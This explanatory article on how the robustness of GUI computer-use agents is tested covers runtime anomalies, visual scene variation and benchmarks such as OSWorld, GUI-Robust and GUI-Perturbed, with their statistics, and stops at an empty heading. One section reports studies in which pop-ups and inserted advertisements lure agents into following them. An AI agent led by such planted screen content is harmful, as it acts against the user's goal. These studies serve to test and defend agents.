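# Runtime anomalies and visual variation: how the robustness of GUI agents is tested

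## How a GUI agent works and where a disturbance can enter

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus designed for people. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Typical tasks are small office jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document or copying exam marks into a spreadsheet. The approach is attractive because the agent needs no special connection to the programs involved, but relying on the screen also means that anything that happens there can interfere with the task.

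Programs crash, connections drop and cookie notices cover the page. Users choose a dark theme or shrink the browser view to 70%. Robustness is how well an agent's success rate holds up under such conditions. Researchers have mostly tested two kinds of disturbance separately, and these affect different parts of the agent's working cycle. A runtime anomaly is an unexpected event during a task, such as a pop-up, an error dialog, a crash or a lost connection, that changes what the agent must do next. Scene variation is a change in how the screen looks before the agent acts, such as a different zoom level, font or theme, that doesn't change the right action.

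### The loop

A present-day agent is built around a multimodal language model, which is trained on text and images and can take in an instruction and a screenshot and write out the next step. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalises the agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step on incomplete information.

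The state, sₜ, is everything true of the computer at step t: which programs are running, what the files contain, whether the network is up, what text already sits in a form. The observation, oₜ, is the part of this that reaches the agent, usually a screenshot. From it the agent produces an action, aₜ, which in OSWorld is a line of Python code such as `click(300, 540)`. The transition function T then gives the next state:

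sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The computer returns a new screenshot, oₜ₊₁, and the next round starts. The run ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to mark the task as impossible, or reaches the step limit (15 in the 2024 experiments). A script then inspects the computer and assigns a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent also keeps a record of what it has done. In *GUI-Perturbed*'s version of the notation (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), the model's choice at step t depends on the instruction, every observation so far, and its own earlier reasoning and actions. Practical systems shorten this record. Xie and colleagues supplied only the three most recent observations and actions, and other builders supply summaries that the model writes after each step. Either way, much of the agent's information about its own progress is text that was accurate when the model wrote it, and only a new observation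 can correct it if it is now out of date.

The two versions differ in a small way that matters for robustness. Xie and colleagues wrote T as a function of only the state and the agent's action, so nothing but the agent can change the computer's state. Wang and colleagues wrote it as a probability, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which allows for events that the agent did not cause. This fits a real desktop better, because other programs open windows and someone may knock the mouse.

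### Grounding, pixels and layout data

Once the model has chosen a button to press, it has to locate it on the screen. This step, turning a description in words into a screen position, is called grounding. It was a major weakness of early agents. In a sample of 550 failures, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75%, often after a sound plan. Grounding has improved a lot since then. In the June 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a score of 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test on screenshots of professional software, and 90.7% when the model could crop the image and run code. The targets in that test fill less than 0.1% of the screen on average, which on a 1920 × 1080 display would be a square about 45 pixels wide.

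Agents can use the accessibility tree alongside screenshots or instead of them. Operating systems keep this structured list of on-screen elements, with their names, types, positions and sizes, mainly for screen-reading software. OSWorld can supply the tree in XML, a text format for nested data, so even a model that takes no images can read a button's coordinates. Another method, Set-of-Mark, draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model need only name a number. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 completed 12.24% of tasks with the tree alone, while the best model working from plain screenshots completed 5.80%. But the tree is long, not all software provides a usable one, and Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to prevail in the long run.

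The effect of a disturbance depends partly on which input the agent uses. Zooming out changes nearly every pixel of a page, but the tree still contains an entry named "Submit", with new coordinates. A dialog adds both pixels and entries, and it has to go away before the task can continue, whichever input the agent uses.

The model's training also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model to make the answers in recorded examples more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and developers adjust it to make the kinds of attempts that earn more reward more likely. One such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

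### Recorded screens and running software

A static benchmark consists of recorded screenshots, each with a correct answer. Mind2Web, a well-known source of such recordings, covers 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. The agent proposes an action, the scorer compares it with what a human did at that point, and the agent then receives the next recorded screenshot regardless of its answer. This kind of test takes few resources and is exactly repeatable. It also makes failures easy to locate, because each test uses a single screenshot and instruction, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

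A recording contains only one route through a task. A user can copy text through the menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but if the recording uses the menu, a scorer that accepts only the recorded route marks the shortcut wrong. This was Xie and colleagues' main criticism of earlier datasets. Static benchmarks are also limited when testing robustness. They can present a picture of an error dialog and score the agent's next move, but they cannot show whether the agent has recovered five steps later.

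A live benchmark runs real software, so the agent's actions have effects. OSWorld does this in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset to a saved state. A scoring script checks the result, such as whether a file exists with the right contents, however the agent reached it. Live runs are slower and harder to set up, and their results vary from one run to the next, which makes effects of a few percentage points harder to measure.

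### OSWorld and AndroidWorld

Two live task sets provide a shared basis for later work on robustness. OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The tasks involve a web browser, an email client, office programs, an image editor and similar software, and 101 of them use more than one application. Thirty are impossible by design, and the agent succeeds on those by reporting that they can't be done. People unfamiliar with the tasks completed about 72% of them.

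The early agent scores are out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5, averaging first attempts over five runs with up to 100 steps per task. It used 361 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition from July 2025. The other eight depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, says on its *OSWorld* page that it accepts results with or without them. The group released a separate and much harder successor in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a skilled human needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each of its 108 tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had completed 41.7% of these tasks in full and earned 77.9% of the available partial credit.

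*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the counterpart for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Pixel 6. Each run starts from the same system version and clock time, 15:34 on October 15, 2023, but the task content varies. A task such as "send a text message" is a template. The benchmark fills in a new number and message from a random seed, then checks the phone's databases to see whether the message was sent. Humans completed 80.0% of the tasks, while the best agent at the time, built on GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6%. By October 2025, developers were reporting agents with success rates above 90%.

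Robustness researchers call task sets of this kind clean, meaning that nobody has added a disturbance, but the tasks can still have faults. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld task by task, judged that about 10% of its tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid, and that another 10% or so rely on live websites that may change. XLANG Lab dealt with more than 300 issues in the July 2025 repair, and by Epoch AI's count another 10% of the instructions have changed since. A clean score from 2024 therefore can't serve as the baseline for a disturbed run in 2026, and the tester has to run both conditions on the same version. Even then, broken tasks that fail in both conditions make the measured effect smaller. If a disturbance lowers the score on valid tasks by 20 points and a tenth of the set always fails, the measured drop is 18 points.

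Epoch AI also found that an agent can finish about 15% of OSWorld tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with code in a further 30%. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a short program barely depends on where the buttons are, so its score may hold up under a changed layout even if it reads the screen poorly.

AndroidWorld measures how much scores vary without any disturbance. Rawles and colleagues ran the same GPT-4 Turbo agent with three random seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, a spread of almost seven points. Results also differed when they repeated a task with identical parameters. They then moved the agent to an older phone with an older Android version, a mild form of scene variation, and got 28.4%, well within that spread. Comparing a single clean run with a single disturbed run could therefore show a five-point drop that is due only to chance.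 A paired test, which runs the same task with and without the disturbance, removes the variation that comes from the choice of tasks, but only repeated runs help with the model's own randomness.

*AndroidWorld* draws new names and dates, but it does not systematically vary themes or the data already in the apps, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes.

### Anomalies and scene variation

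Wang and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of disturbance in their survey of related work, published in April 2026, where they contrast the "runtime anomalies" of an earlier dataset with their own focus on "pre-action visual and instruction variation". The earlier dataset, *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), contains seven kinds of anomaly in recorded screenshots. Wang and colleagues instead redrew saved web pages with changed zoom, text size or style before the model gave its answer. They also varied the wording of instructions.

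Scene variation and runtime anomalies have been called complementary approaches, but without a definition of either term. The notation allows a more precise distinction. Scene variation changes the rendering, the step that turns a state into an observation, while the correct action stays the same. A runtime anomaly changes the state itself or the transition to the next one, and therefore changes the plan.

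Suppose an agent has filled in a form and only has to click Submit. The button's centre is at pixel (900, 600), measured from the top-left corner of the screen, so if nothing disturbs the agent, the correct action is `click(900, 600)`.

(a) The page is at 70% zoom when the agent takes its screenshot. If everything shrinks towards the top-left corner, the button now sits at (0.7 × 900, 0.7 × 600), which is (630, 420). The form is as complete as before and the next step is still to click Submit. An agent that repeats the old coordinates hits whatever used to be at about (1286, 857). (Real browsers often rearrange a page when the zoom changes, so a button can also move in less predictable ways.)

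(b) A dialog covers the button and appears in the screenshot. A click at (900, 600) would now hit the dialog, so the agent has to deal with it before clicking Submit. This may take some judgement, because clicking "OK" is harmless on a notice about updates but can lose work if the dialog asks whether to discard changes.

(c) The same dialog opens between the screenshot and the click. The screenshot shows the button clearly, and the agent answers `click(900, 600)`, which is correct for that image, but the click lands on the dialog and presses whatever is there. Better grounding cannot prevent this. The agent would need to check the screen again immediately before clicking, or recognize from the next screenshot that the form was not submitted. Slow models leave more time for a dialog to open before the click. Rawles and colleagues found in 2024 that agents took about three times as long as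 people on a task.

(d) The app has crashed. The screenshot shows a home screen, but the agent has recorded opening a form and filling in six fields. That record was accurate when the model wrote it. The agent should now reopen the app, check which entries survived, fill in the rest and then submit the form. An agent that relies on its record will look for a Submit button that is no longer there or, if the app reopens on a blank form, submit it empty.

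Version (a) leaves the action the same only at the level of "click Submit". The coordinates change, so `click(900, 600)` and `click(630, 420)` are different actions at the pixel level, and the agent needs grounding to get from "click Submit" to the right pixels. For an agent that picks numbered elements, the action can stay exactly the same. Scene variation is therefore chiefly a test of grounding, whereas versions (b) and (d) require a new plan even from an agent that grounds perfectly. Version (c) is also an anomaly, though the agent has no sign that anything is wrong when it clicks.

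Some disturbances partly fit both definitions. A cookie banner that is present when a page loads appears in the first screenshot, before the agent has done anything, so its timing resembles that of scene variation. But if it blocks the page, the agent has to dismiss it, and Yang and colleagues count it among their anomalies. A change of screen resolution halfway through a task happens at runtime, like an anomaly, but the agent's next step stays the same and only the coordinates move. A disturbance's effect on the plan seems to predict what an agent will find hard better than its timing does. Still, the resolution change resembles an anomaly in more than timing, because it makes any coordinates in the agent's record out of date.

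Papers classify disturbances differently. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to the OSWorld tasks and sorted them by the part of the notation they affect: the observation, the transition or the environment's state. It groups pop-ups and resolution changes together as "visual disruptors". This is reasonable for a pop-up in an empty corner of the screen, which the agent can ignore. It understates the problem when the pop-up covers Submit, because the agent must act on the pop-up before it can do anything else. Tests with the same label can therefore differ in difficulty, depending on where the pop-up opens and whether it blocks the rest of the screen.

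### Percentage points and relative decline

Studies in this field report the effect of a disturbance in two ways that are easy to confuse. The net drop is the success rate without the disturbance minus the success rate with it, in percentage points. The relative decline is the net drop divided by the success rate without the disturbance. A fall from 50% to 40% is a net drop of 10 points and a relative decline of 20%.

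Which of two drops in accuracy is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. When Wang and colleagues reduced the zoom to 70%, the accuracy of UI-TARS-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model built for GUI work, fell from 91.0% to 84.9% on instructions that name the target and from 35.0% to 29.6% on instructions that describe the target by its position next to something else. The drop for named targets was slightly larger in percentage points, roughly 6 against 5, but much smaller in relative terms, about 7% against 15%.

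Sources do not always say whether a drop is relative or in percentage points. In an early experiment, Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which an agent built on GPT-4V did fairly well, with 50.79% success. They then moved the window, shrank it or covered the screen with unrelated programs at the start of each task. They reported a performance drop "to over 60% to even 80%". A success rate of 50.79% cannot fall by 60 percentage points, so the figure must be relative, and success most likely fell to between 10% and 20%. Part of that drop may be a selection effect. If the 50.79% came from the same runs used to pick the tasks, some of the drop would have appeared on a second try with nothing disturbed.

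Absolute and relative decline are both unreliable measures for weak agents. An agent that completes 12% of its tasks can lose at most 12 percentage points, so it may look more robust than one that starts at 85% and loses 20. Relative decline corrects for this but becomes erratic when the starting success rate is near zero. An agent that goes from four successes in a hundred tasks to two has declined by 50% because of a difference of two tasks.

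## GUI-Robust: anomalies recorded in screenshots

GUI-Robust is a static benchmark from June 2025 that includes anomalies people encountered while using ordinary software. It contains 5,318 recorded tasks from 392 websites and Windows desktop applications, in Chinese and English. Of these, 4,414 are routine tasks in a single program, 503 also require looking something up, 201 cross between two programs, and 200 (3.8%) involve an anomaly. Each screenshot comes with the correct action and the area where a click has to land.

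Yang and colleagues called GUI-Robust the first dataset designed to test robustness in abnormal situations. That claim is slightly overstated, because *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had appeared a month earlier with phone tasks full of pop-ups and advertisements.

### Seven anomalies and two extra actions

Agents in GUI-Robust can click, enter text, retrieve information and open a program or website. For the abnormal tasks, Yang and colleagues added a "wait" action and a "human" action, which passes the problem and a short description of it to a person. They defined seven types of anomaly, each with an expected response.

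| Anomaly | What happens | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed action | The previous click or entry has no effect | Report it, then repeat the action |
| Login page | The site unexpectedly asks the user to sign in | Report it |
| Captcha | A puzzle meant to keep out automated programs appears | Report it |
| Advertisement | An ad covers something the agent needs | Report it, then close the ad |
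| Cookie dialog | A consent notice blocks the page | Report it, then accept cookies |
| Slow loading | The page stays in its loading state | Report it, then wait |
| Lost network | The page fails to load | Report it |

The seven anomaly types do not include application crashes or generic error dialogs, such as a notice that a file could not be saved. Later papers sometimes describe the dataset as if it included such dialogs.

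Every response in the answer key begins with a report, even when the agent could clear the obstacle itself. An agent that closes an advertisement without reporting it has probably done what the user wanted, but it has skipped a step in the key. Declining cookies also does not match the key. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent follows a particular reporting policy as well as whether it notices the anomaly.

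The agent also has to know the policy. The example prompt in Yang and colleagues' paper, written for a single-step test, lists clicking, entering text and retrieving information, but not "wait" or "human". If the prompt for the abnormal tasks also left these out, that alone would explain many of the failures.

### RevAct: recording first, describing afterwards

People who build GUI datasets usually start by inventing a task. An annotator then plans the steps, carries them out, takes a screenshot at each one and labels everything by hand. Yang and colleagues reversed this order in a procedure they call RevAct.

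1. Volunteers use websites and programs they already know. Robotic process automation software, which companies normally use to automate office routines, saves a screenshot and the position of the element at every action.
2. An object detector, YOLOv8, classifies the element that the volunteer used. A button or link implies a click, and an input box implies typed text. Text-recognition software reads any words on the element.
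3. Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model, writes a description of each step and then condenses these into an instruction for the whole task.
4. People check the descriptions and correct them.

Ten annotators judged the model's descriptions for standard tasks. In Chinese, 78.63% of the step descriptions and 72.57% of the task descriptions were accurate, compared with 71.71% and 86.67% in English. Yang and colleagues give no separate figures for abnormal tasks. The procedure probably needs more human help with those, because YOLOv8 was unreliable for anything other than clicks and text entry, and people had to fix the other actions.

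Yang and colleagues report that RevAct is more than 19 times faster than manual work. Ten annotators needed about 150 minutes to produce 100 tasks by hand, but only 7.8 minutes to review 100 tasks from RevAct. Per task, that is 15 minutes of one person's time by hand and 47 seconds with RevAct. The 47 seconds leaves out the volunteers' recording sessions, which Yang and colleagues call negligible. It is also a short time to check several screenshots and rewrite the instruction if needed, given that more than a quarter of the Chinese instructions are wrong.

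RevAct is useful for robustness research mainly because its anomalies come from real use. Yang and colleagues write that they "emerged organically" from people's activity. In *D-GARA*, a later benchmark that triggers anomalies in running Android apps, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead describe GUI-Robust as inserting a screenshot of an alert or pop-up into a normal recording. The two accounts conflict, but Yang and colleagues' account seems more reliable because they are describing their own procedure.

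### How the models did

Five models attempted 302 normal tasks and 197 of the abnormal ones. At each step, the model received the instruction, the current recorded screenshot and its own earlier answers. A task counted as a success only if every action and every position matched the recording. The table gives each model's percentages on normal tasks, then on abnormal tasks. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

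| Model | Correct action | Correct position | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.4 → 28.9 | 62.3 → 61.8 | 21.6 → 4.7 |
| CogAgent-9B | 33.1 → 23.5 | 54.3 → 44.4 | 14.4 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 48.5 | 3.0 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 56.3 → 55.1 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 50.6 → 45.2 | 6.8 → 5.1 | 0 → 0 |

Only UI-TARS and CogAgent, the two models built for GUI work, succeeded often enough for their scores to fall much. UI-TARS's success rate fell by 16.9 percentage points, a relative decline of 78%, and CogAgent's by 12.2 points, or 85%. Their scores on the abnormal tasks equal roughly nine and four successes out of 197. Neither score gives a whole number of tasks, so some runs may not have been counted. Yang and colleagues ran each test once and give no error bars.

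The three general-purpose models failed nearly everything, with or without an anomaly, because they could not give the target's position. On a separate test of 1,028 single steps, GPT-4o chose the right action 90.6% of the time and the right position 3.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of GUI-specific training. UI-TARS-1.5 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL, and on the same test the seven-billion-parameter versions of the two scored 78.3% and 4.8% for position. Training may not explain all of that gap, which could also arise if the scorer and the model used different coordinate scales, for instance because the software had resized the image.

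The large drops for UI-TARS and CogAgent do not isolate the effect of the anomalies, because the normal and abnormal tasks are different tasks and an anomaly usually adds steps. A task counts as a success only if every step is right, so extra steps lower the score even if they are no harder than the rest. Suppose an agent completes 21.6% of tasks with four steps, like the paper's example of finding a comic book on Amazon. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, its chance of getting each one right is the fourth root of 0.216, about 68%. Adding two steps of the same difficulty, a report and a click to close an advertisement, would lower its success rate to about 10%. This calculation is crude, since real successes probably cluster in short, easy tasks, but it suggests that length alone could cause a good part of the drop.

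Yang and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose models are more alert to anomalies than GUI-specific ones, because they choose the right action more often on abnormal tasks. But they also choose it more often on normal tasks. GPT-4o's lead over UI-TARS grew from 21 points on normal tasks to 26 on abnormal ones, which gives the claim some support, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's lead shrank slightly, from 22 points to 20. Most steps in an abnormal task are also presumably ordinary, so the average is a poor measure of how models act when the anomaly appears.

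The paper does not report results separately for the seven anomaly types, so readers can't tell whether captchas caused more trouble than cookie dialogs. It describes one failure, on the Chinese classified-ads site 58.com. When a login page appeared, UI-TARS answered "click 58.com" instead of reporting the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that this would send the agent into an endless loop of redirects.

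### What happens after a mistake

That loop never occurred in the test, because the agent saw only recorded screenshots. In the interface that Yang and colleagues published, the evaluation software gives the agent the complete list of screenshots for a task and requires one answer for each, so even the number of steps is fixed before the agent begins.

An agent might, for example, ignore a cookie dialog and click a link behind it. On a real page the dialog would typically still be there, but the recording in GUI-Robust moves on to a page without it, because the person who made the recording had accepted the cookies. The agent has already failed the task, but the scorer keeps marking its actions on pages that it would not have reached. The agent's list of earlier answers still contains the mistaken click, so the list contradicts the screenshot in a way that would not happen on a real computer.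 Whether the agent could have noticed and corrected the mistake remains unknown.

Chen and colleagues compare this to teacher forcing, a method of training language models in which the model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even if its own previous prediction was wrong. They also object that fewer than 4% of the cases are abnormal. This is true but matters little for the scores, because Yang and colleagues scored the abnormal tasks separately, and there are 200 of them, compared with 152 in D-GARA. Chen and colleagues also call the anomalies "shallow and reversible", because agents can click through them and continue along the original path. That description fits advertisements and cookie dialogs better than captchas or a lost network connection. It also seems hard to reconcile with the success rates, which were all below 5%, although the strict scoring rule may explain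 much of that.

*MobileBench-OL* (2026), a Chinese phone benchmark, uses the same four kinds of obstructing page (logins, captchas, advertisements and cookie dialogs) but makes failing to respond to them more serious. The page stays on the screen until the agent closes it, and any other action has no effect on the phone, so an agent that ignores it gets stuck. Work on recovery has also moved to running software. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* introduces GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 executable test cases that is separate from GUI-Robust despite the similar name.

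Scoring agents against a single recorded route is a separate problem, and *SMAN-Bench*, the 2026 successor to Mobile-Bench-v2, gives some idea of its size. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first scored agents against one recorded path, then in a network of recorded pages where several routes could succeed and the agent's choices determined which page came next. GPT-4o's success on simple tasks rose from 13.5% to 25.5% with one agent framework, while Qwen-VL-Max's fell from 20.5% to 12.6% with another. The second method accepts more solutions, but it also lets an agent's mistakes affect its later steps. Either effect can be the larger one, so a score from a single recorded path can be too low or too high.

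Yang and colleagues acknowledge the static format and the single route as limitations. They also note that the seven predefined anomaly types leave out compound failures, such as consecutive authentication prompts, and operations the user lacks permission for. They plan to add pop-ups that take several steps to dismiss, more varied captchas and access violations. Eventually they want to replace the recordings with simulated environments and score whether the agent reaches the goal and recovers from errors.

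### Pop-ups and advertisements in two other static tests

Recorded or simulated screens are better suited to the narrower question of what an agent does when it first sees a pop-up. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces 1,198 simulated screenshots containing material irrelevant to the user's goal. The largest group, 662 screenshots, shows a pop-up over a web shop's homepage. GPT-4 wrote the advertisements, notifications and alerts. The correct action is to close the pop-up, using a button such as "No thanks" or the cross in the corner.

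The scoring separates two failures that GUI-Robust combines. An answer is "distracted" if it follows the pop-up's suggestion and "invalid" if it names no action available on the screen. Given only the goal and the screenshot, GPT-4o dismissed 86.6% of the pop-ups, followed 6.5% and gave invalid answers to 6.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dismissed 77.3% and followed 11.9%. GLM-4V, a weaker general model, dismissed 4.5% and followed 59.1%.

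Ma and colleagues then made the screen easier to read by listing the available actions in the prompt. Invalid answers almost disappeared for the stronger models, but distraction increased. GPT-4o followed 26.0% of the pop-ups, and the share it dismissed fell to 73.0%. Its distraction rose much more than its invalid answers fell, so the list must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. With the list, GPT-4V dismissed more pop-ups (83.3%, up from 67.4%) but also followed more (16.3%, up from 6.6%).

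The tests used 2024 models and variations of one simulated homepage, where the user's goal was only to browse the site. Ma and colleagues say that their distractions do not cover every vulnerable situation and that they did not measure how serious the consequences would be. Following an advertisement for a coupon therefore counts the same as accepting a paid subscription.

SMAN-Bench contains two kinds of noise. For the first, Xu and colleagues recorded 100 tasks in 20 phone apps with heavy advertising, without clearing logins, updates, permission requests or subscription offers beforehand. Each recording has at least five noisy steps, and in some the recorder deliberately tapped an advertisement to create a detour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 15.5% of these tasks, compared with 39.0% of the complex tasks in ordinary apps. The noisy tasks are also longer, averaging 12.7 steps against 8.2,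 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, a weakness it shares with the one in GUI-Robust. Recording also removes some of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues mention advertisements that vanish after a countdown, so that a slow agent taps whatever is underneath, but a screenshot doesn't change while the agent decides.

The second kind is closer to a paired test. Xu and colleagues took 2,504 existing phone recordings and inserted one of more than 150 advertisements at a random step in each, hiding the button the agent was supposed to press. The overall share of correct steps fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 43.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 48.6% to 45.1% for OS-Atlas-7B, a model built for GUI work. But on the steps with an advertisement, the two models were right only 17.4% and 21.7% of the time, respectively. One bad step in a long recording hardly affects the average, so GPT-4o's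 one-point fall in GUI-Robust could hide a similar drop on the steps with anomalies.

Training on recordings with inserted advertisements raised those figures sharply. When the training data contained largely the same advertisements as the test, in the same positions, Qwen2-VL-7B got 75.8% of the advertisement steps right and OS-Atlas-7B got 79.6%. With different advertisements in training, they got 49.9% and 55.5%. A little over half of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar advertisements, and the rest seems to have come from memorising particular images.

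## GUI-Perturbed: the same page redrawn before the agent acts

GUI-Robust used different tasks for its normal and abnormal conditions. In GUI-Perturbed, a static benchmark of scene variation, Wang and colleagues instead asked models to find the same button or field on a saved web page before and after the page's appearance changed. They also described each target in two ways, once by name and once by what it was next to.

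Wang and colleagues criticise earlier grounding tests for showing each screenshot only once, with one instruction. On such a test, a model that has learned where search boxes usually sit can score as well as one that recognises a search box. They call this the "white rectangle problem" and give the example of a model that confuses the formula bar in Google Sheets with a browser search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

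### Redrawing a page

The pages come from the Mind2Web archives, which hold each page's code as well as its images. A script can therefore change individual elements before a browser redraws the page. For each recorded step, the pipeline works as follows.

1. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers by script, opens the archived page.
2. The script applies one of four variants. "Original" leaves the page alone. "Style" applies a randomly chosen visual design and shuffles the order of buttons. "Precision" shrinks the whole page to 70%. "Text shrink" reduces fonts to 80% of their size, with a minimum of 11 pixels.
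3. The script finds the target again and records its new bounding box, the rectangle that a correct click has to hit.
4. It picks the nearest other element that a user can interact with as a landmark, and works out whether the target is above, below, left or right of it.
5. It fills in two templates. The direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and the relational instruction uses the landmark ("Click on the button above 'Email'").
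6. It takes a screenshot.

People then checked by hand that each step's bounding box was right, that the page still looked reasonably realistic and that the instruction fitted only one element. They rejected the whole step if any of its four visual variants failed. This left 390 steps, which make 3,120 test items across the four variants and two instruction types.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, every step exists in every version, so the comparisons are complete. The rule probably also makes the test easier than ordinary browsing, because pages where the change hid the target or broke the layout never reached the models.

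The variations are slightly less separate than the design suggests. The style variant changes colours, outlines and button order at once. The pipeline also picks the landmark after altering the page, so when buttons move, the relational instruction can change too. A target described as "above 'Email'" on the original page might now be described as "to the left of 'Cancel'".

### Domain randomization and single steps

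The idea comes from domain randomization in robotics. A robot trained in only one simulated room may come to rely on that room's lighting or the colour of its table, so engineers randomize textures, lighting and colours during training to teach the robot to ignore them. Wang and colleagues treat the archived page as the simulator. Their benchmark uses the variation for testing, and much of it is fixed, such as the zoom, which is always 70%. They also tried using variation for training, in the fine-tuning experiments described below.

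As in other single-step tests, earlier mistakes can't explain a miss. With a direct instruction, the original and zoomed items differ only in the zoom, so a changed result must come from the zoom or from randomness in the model's output.

### Flips and net drops

A prediction is a hit if the predicted point falls inside the target's bounding box, and the hit rate is the share of predictions that are hits. Wang and colleagues ran each step on the original and on the altered page and counted two kinds of change. The count b is the number of steps that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. With n pairs in total:

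flip rate = (b + c) / n

net drop = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs whose result stayed the same. If a visual change did no systematic harm, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The usual statistic, with a small correction for working with whole numbers, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

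A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in twenty. When there were fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues calculated the coin-toss probability exactly.

GUI-Perturbed tested three models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning and with both types of instruction. That gives 12 sets of 390 pairs, or 4,680 pairs for each visual change.

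| Change | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Flip rate | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 |
| Style and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 |

Zoom and style changes flipped almost the same number of predictions between correct and incorrect, 726 and 698 respectively. Zoom made correct predictions wrong twice as often as it made wrong ones correct, while style changes did each about equally often. A user who switched to a restyled page would see about the same overall accuracy, but on roughly one step in twelve the model would miss a target it had hit on the original page.

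The drop was significant in 9 of the 12 separate tests for zoom, 1 of 12 for style and none for smaller text. These tests can't detect small losses, though. With 390 pairs and a 15% flip rate, about 58 pairs flip, and the split must be at least 37 to 21 to be significant. That is a net drop of about four points, well above the 1.2 points measured for style.

For the pooled style counts, the formula gives (58 − 1)² / 698, or about 4.7, which is above the threshold. This overstates the evidence, because the same 390 steps appear 12 times and related models tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the style change probably lowers accuracy by about a point. The weak result for smaller text is less surprising, since 12-pixel text can only shrink to the 11-pixel minimum.

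The flip rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a trivial change flips an answer. In an experiment from *MVP* (2025), adding a 28-pixel border around the screenshot moved the clicks of GTA1-7B, one of the models in GUI-Perturbed, by 193 pixels on average. The model hit 49.8% of targets in a single attempt and 57.5% in at least one of the two versions. If it was equally accurate with and without the border, about 15% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. The experiment used ScreenSpot-Pro, whose targets are much smaller than GUI-Perturbed's, so the flip rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, any slight change to the image might cause some of the instability these models show on restyled pages.

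Styling has a clearer effect when the agent is free to choose. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the look of one item on shopping, travel and news pages and recorded how often four agents clicked on it. A coloured background raised the click rate by 11.7 points on average, while fonts and text colours had no consistent effect. Wang and colleagues cite this as agreeing with their own results, but none of the items was a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows what attracts an agent's clicks and is weak evidence of whether the agent can find a named button.

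### Zoom and the size of the target

GUI-Perturbed tests three models from 2025, each with seven billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a descendant of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GTA1-7B builds on UI-TARS, using GRPO training with a reward for clicks that land on the target. The table gives each model's hit rate in percent on the original page and then at 70% zoom, averaged over the runs with and without reasoning.

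| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 → 83.6 | 45.0 → 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 → 84.9 | 35.0 → 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 → 89.2 | 65.8 → 57.8 |

Every score fell by between 3 and 8 points, and all the drops were statistically significant except the one for Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where things are at one fixed scale. As evidence, they describe models clicking where the target had been at full size, but they do not say how often this happened.

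The zoom also makes the target smaller, which might explain the drop even if the model hasn't memorised any positions. At 70% zoom a button keeps only 49% of its area, so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. The model also has less detail to use. Vision models divide an image into small square patches. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Lens* that models clicking directly on a screenshot hit about 60% of targets that covered at least one patch, but only 7% of those that covered less than half a patch. In one case GPT-6.1-Sol missed a 23-pixel icon in all three attempts, then hit it in all three when the same screenshot was 1.5 times as large.

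Wang and colleagues tested only 70% zoom. Testing 130% as well could help to separate the two explanations, because enlarging the page should hurt performance if models rely on remembered positions and improve it if small targets are the problem.

### "The button above X"

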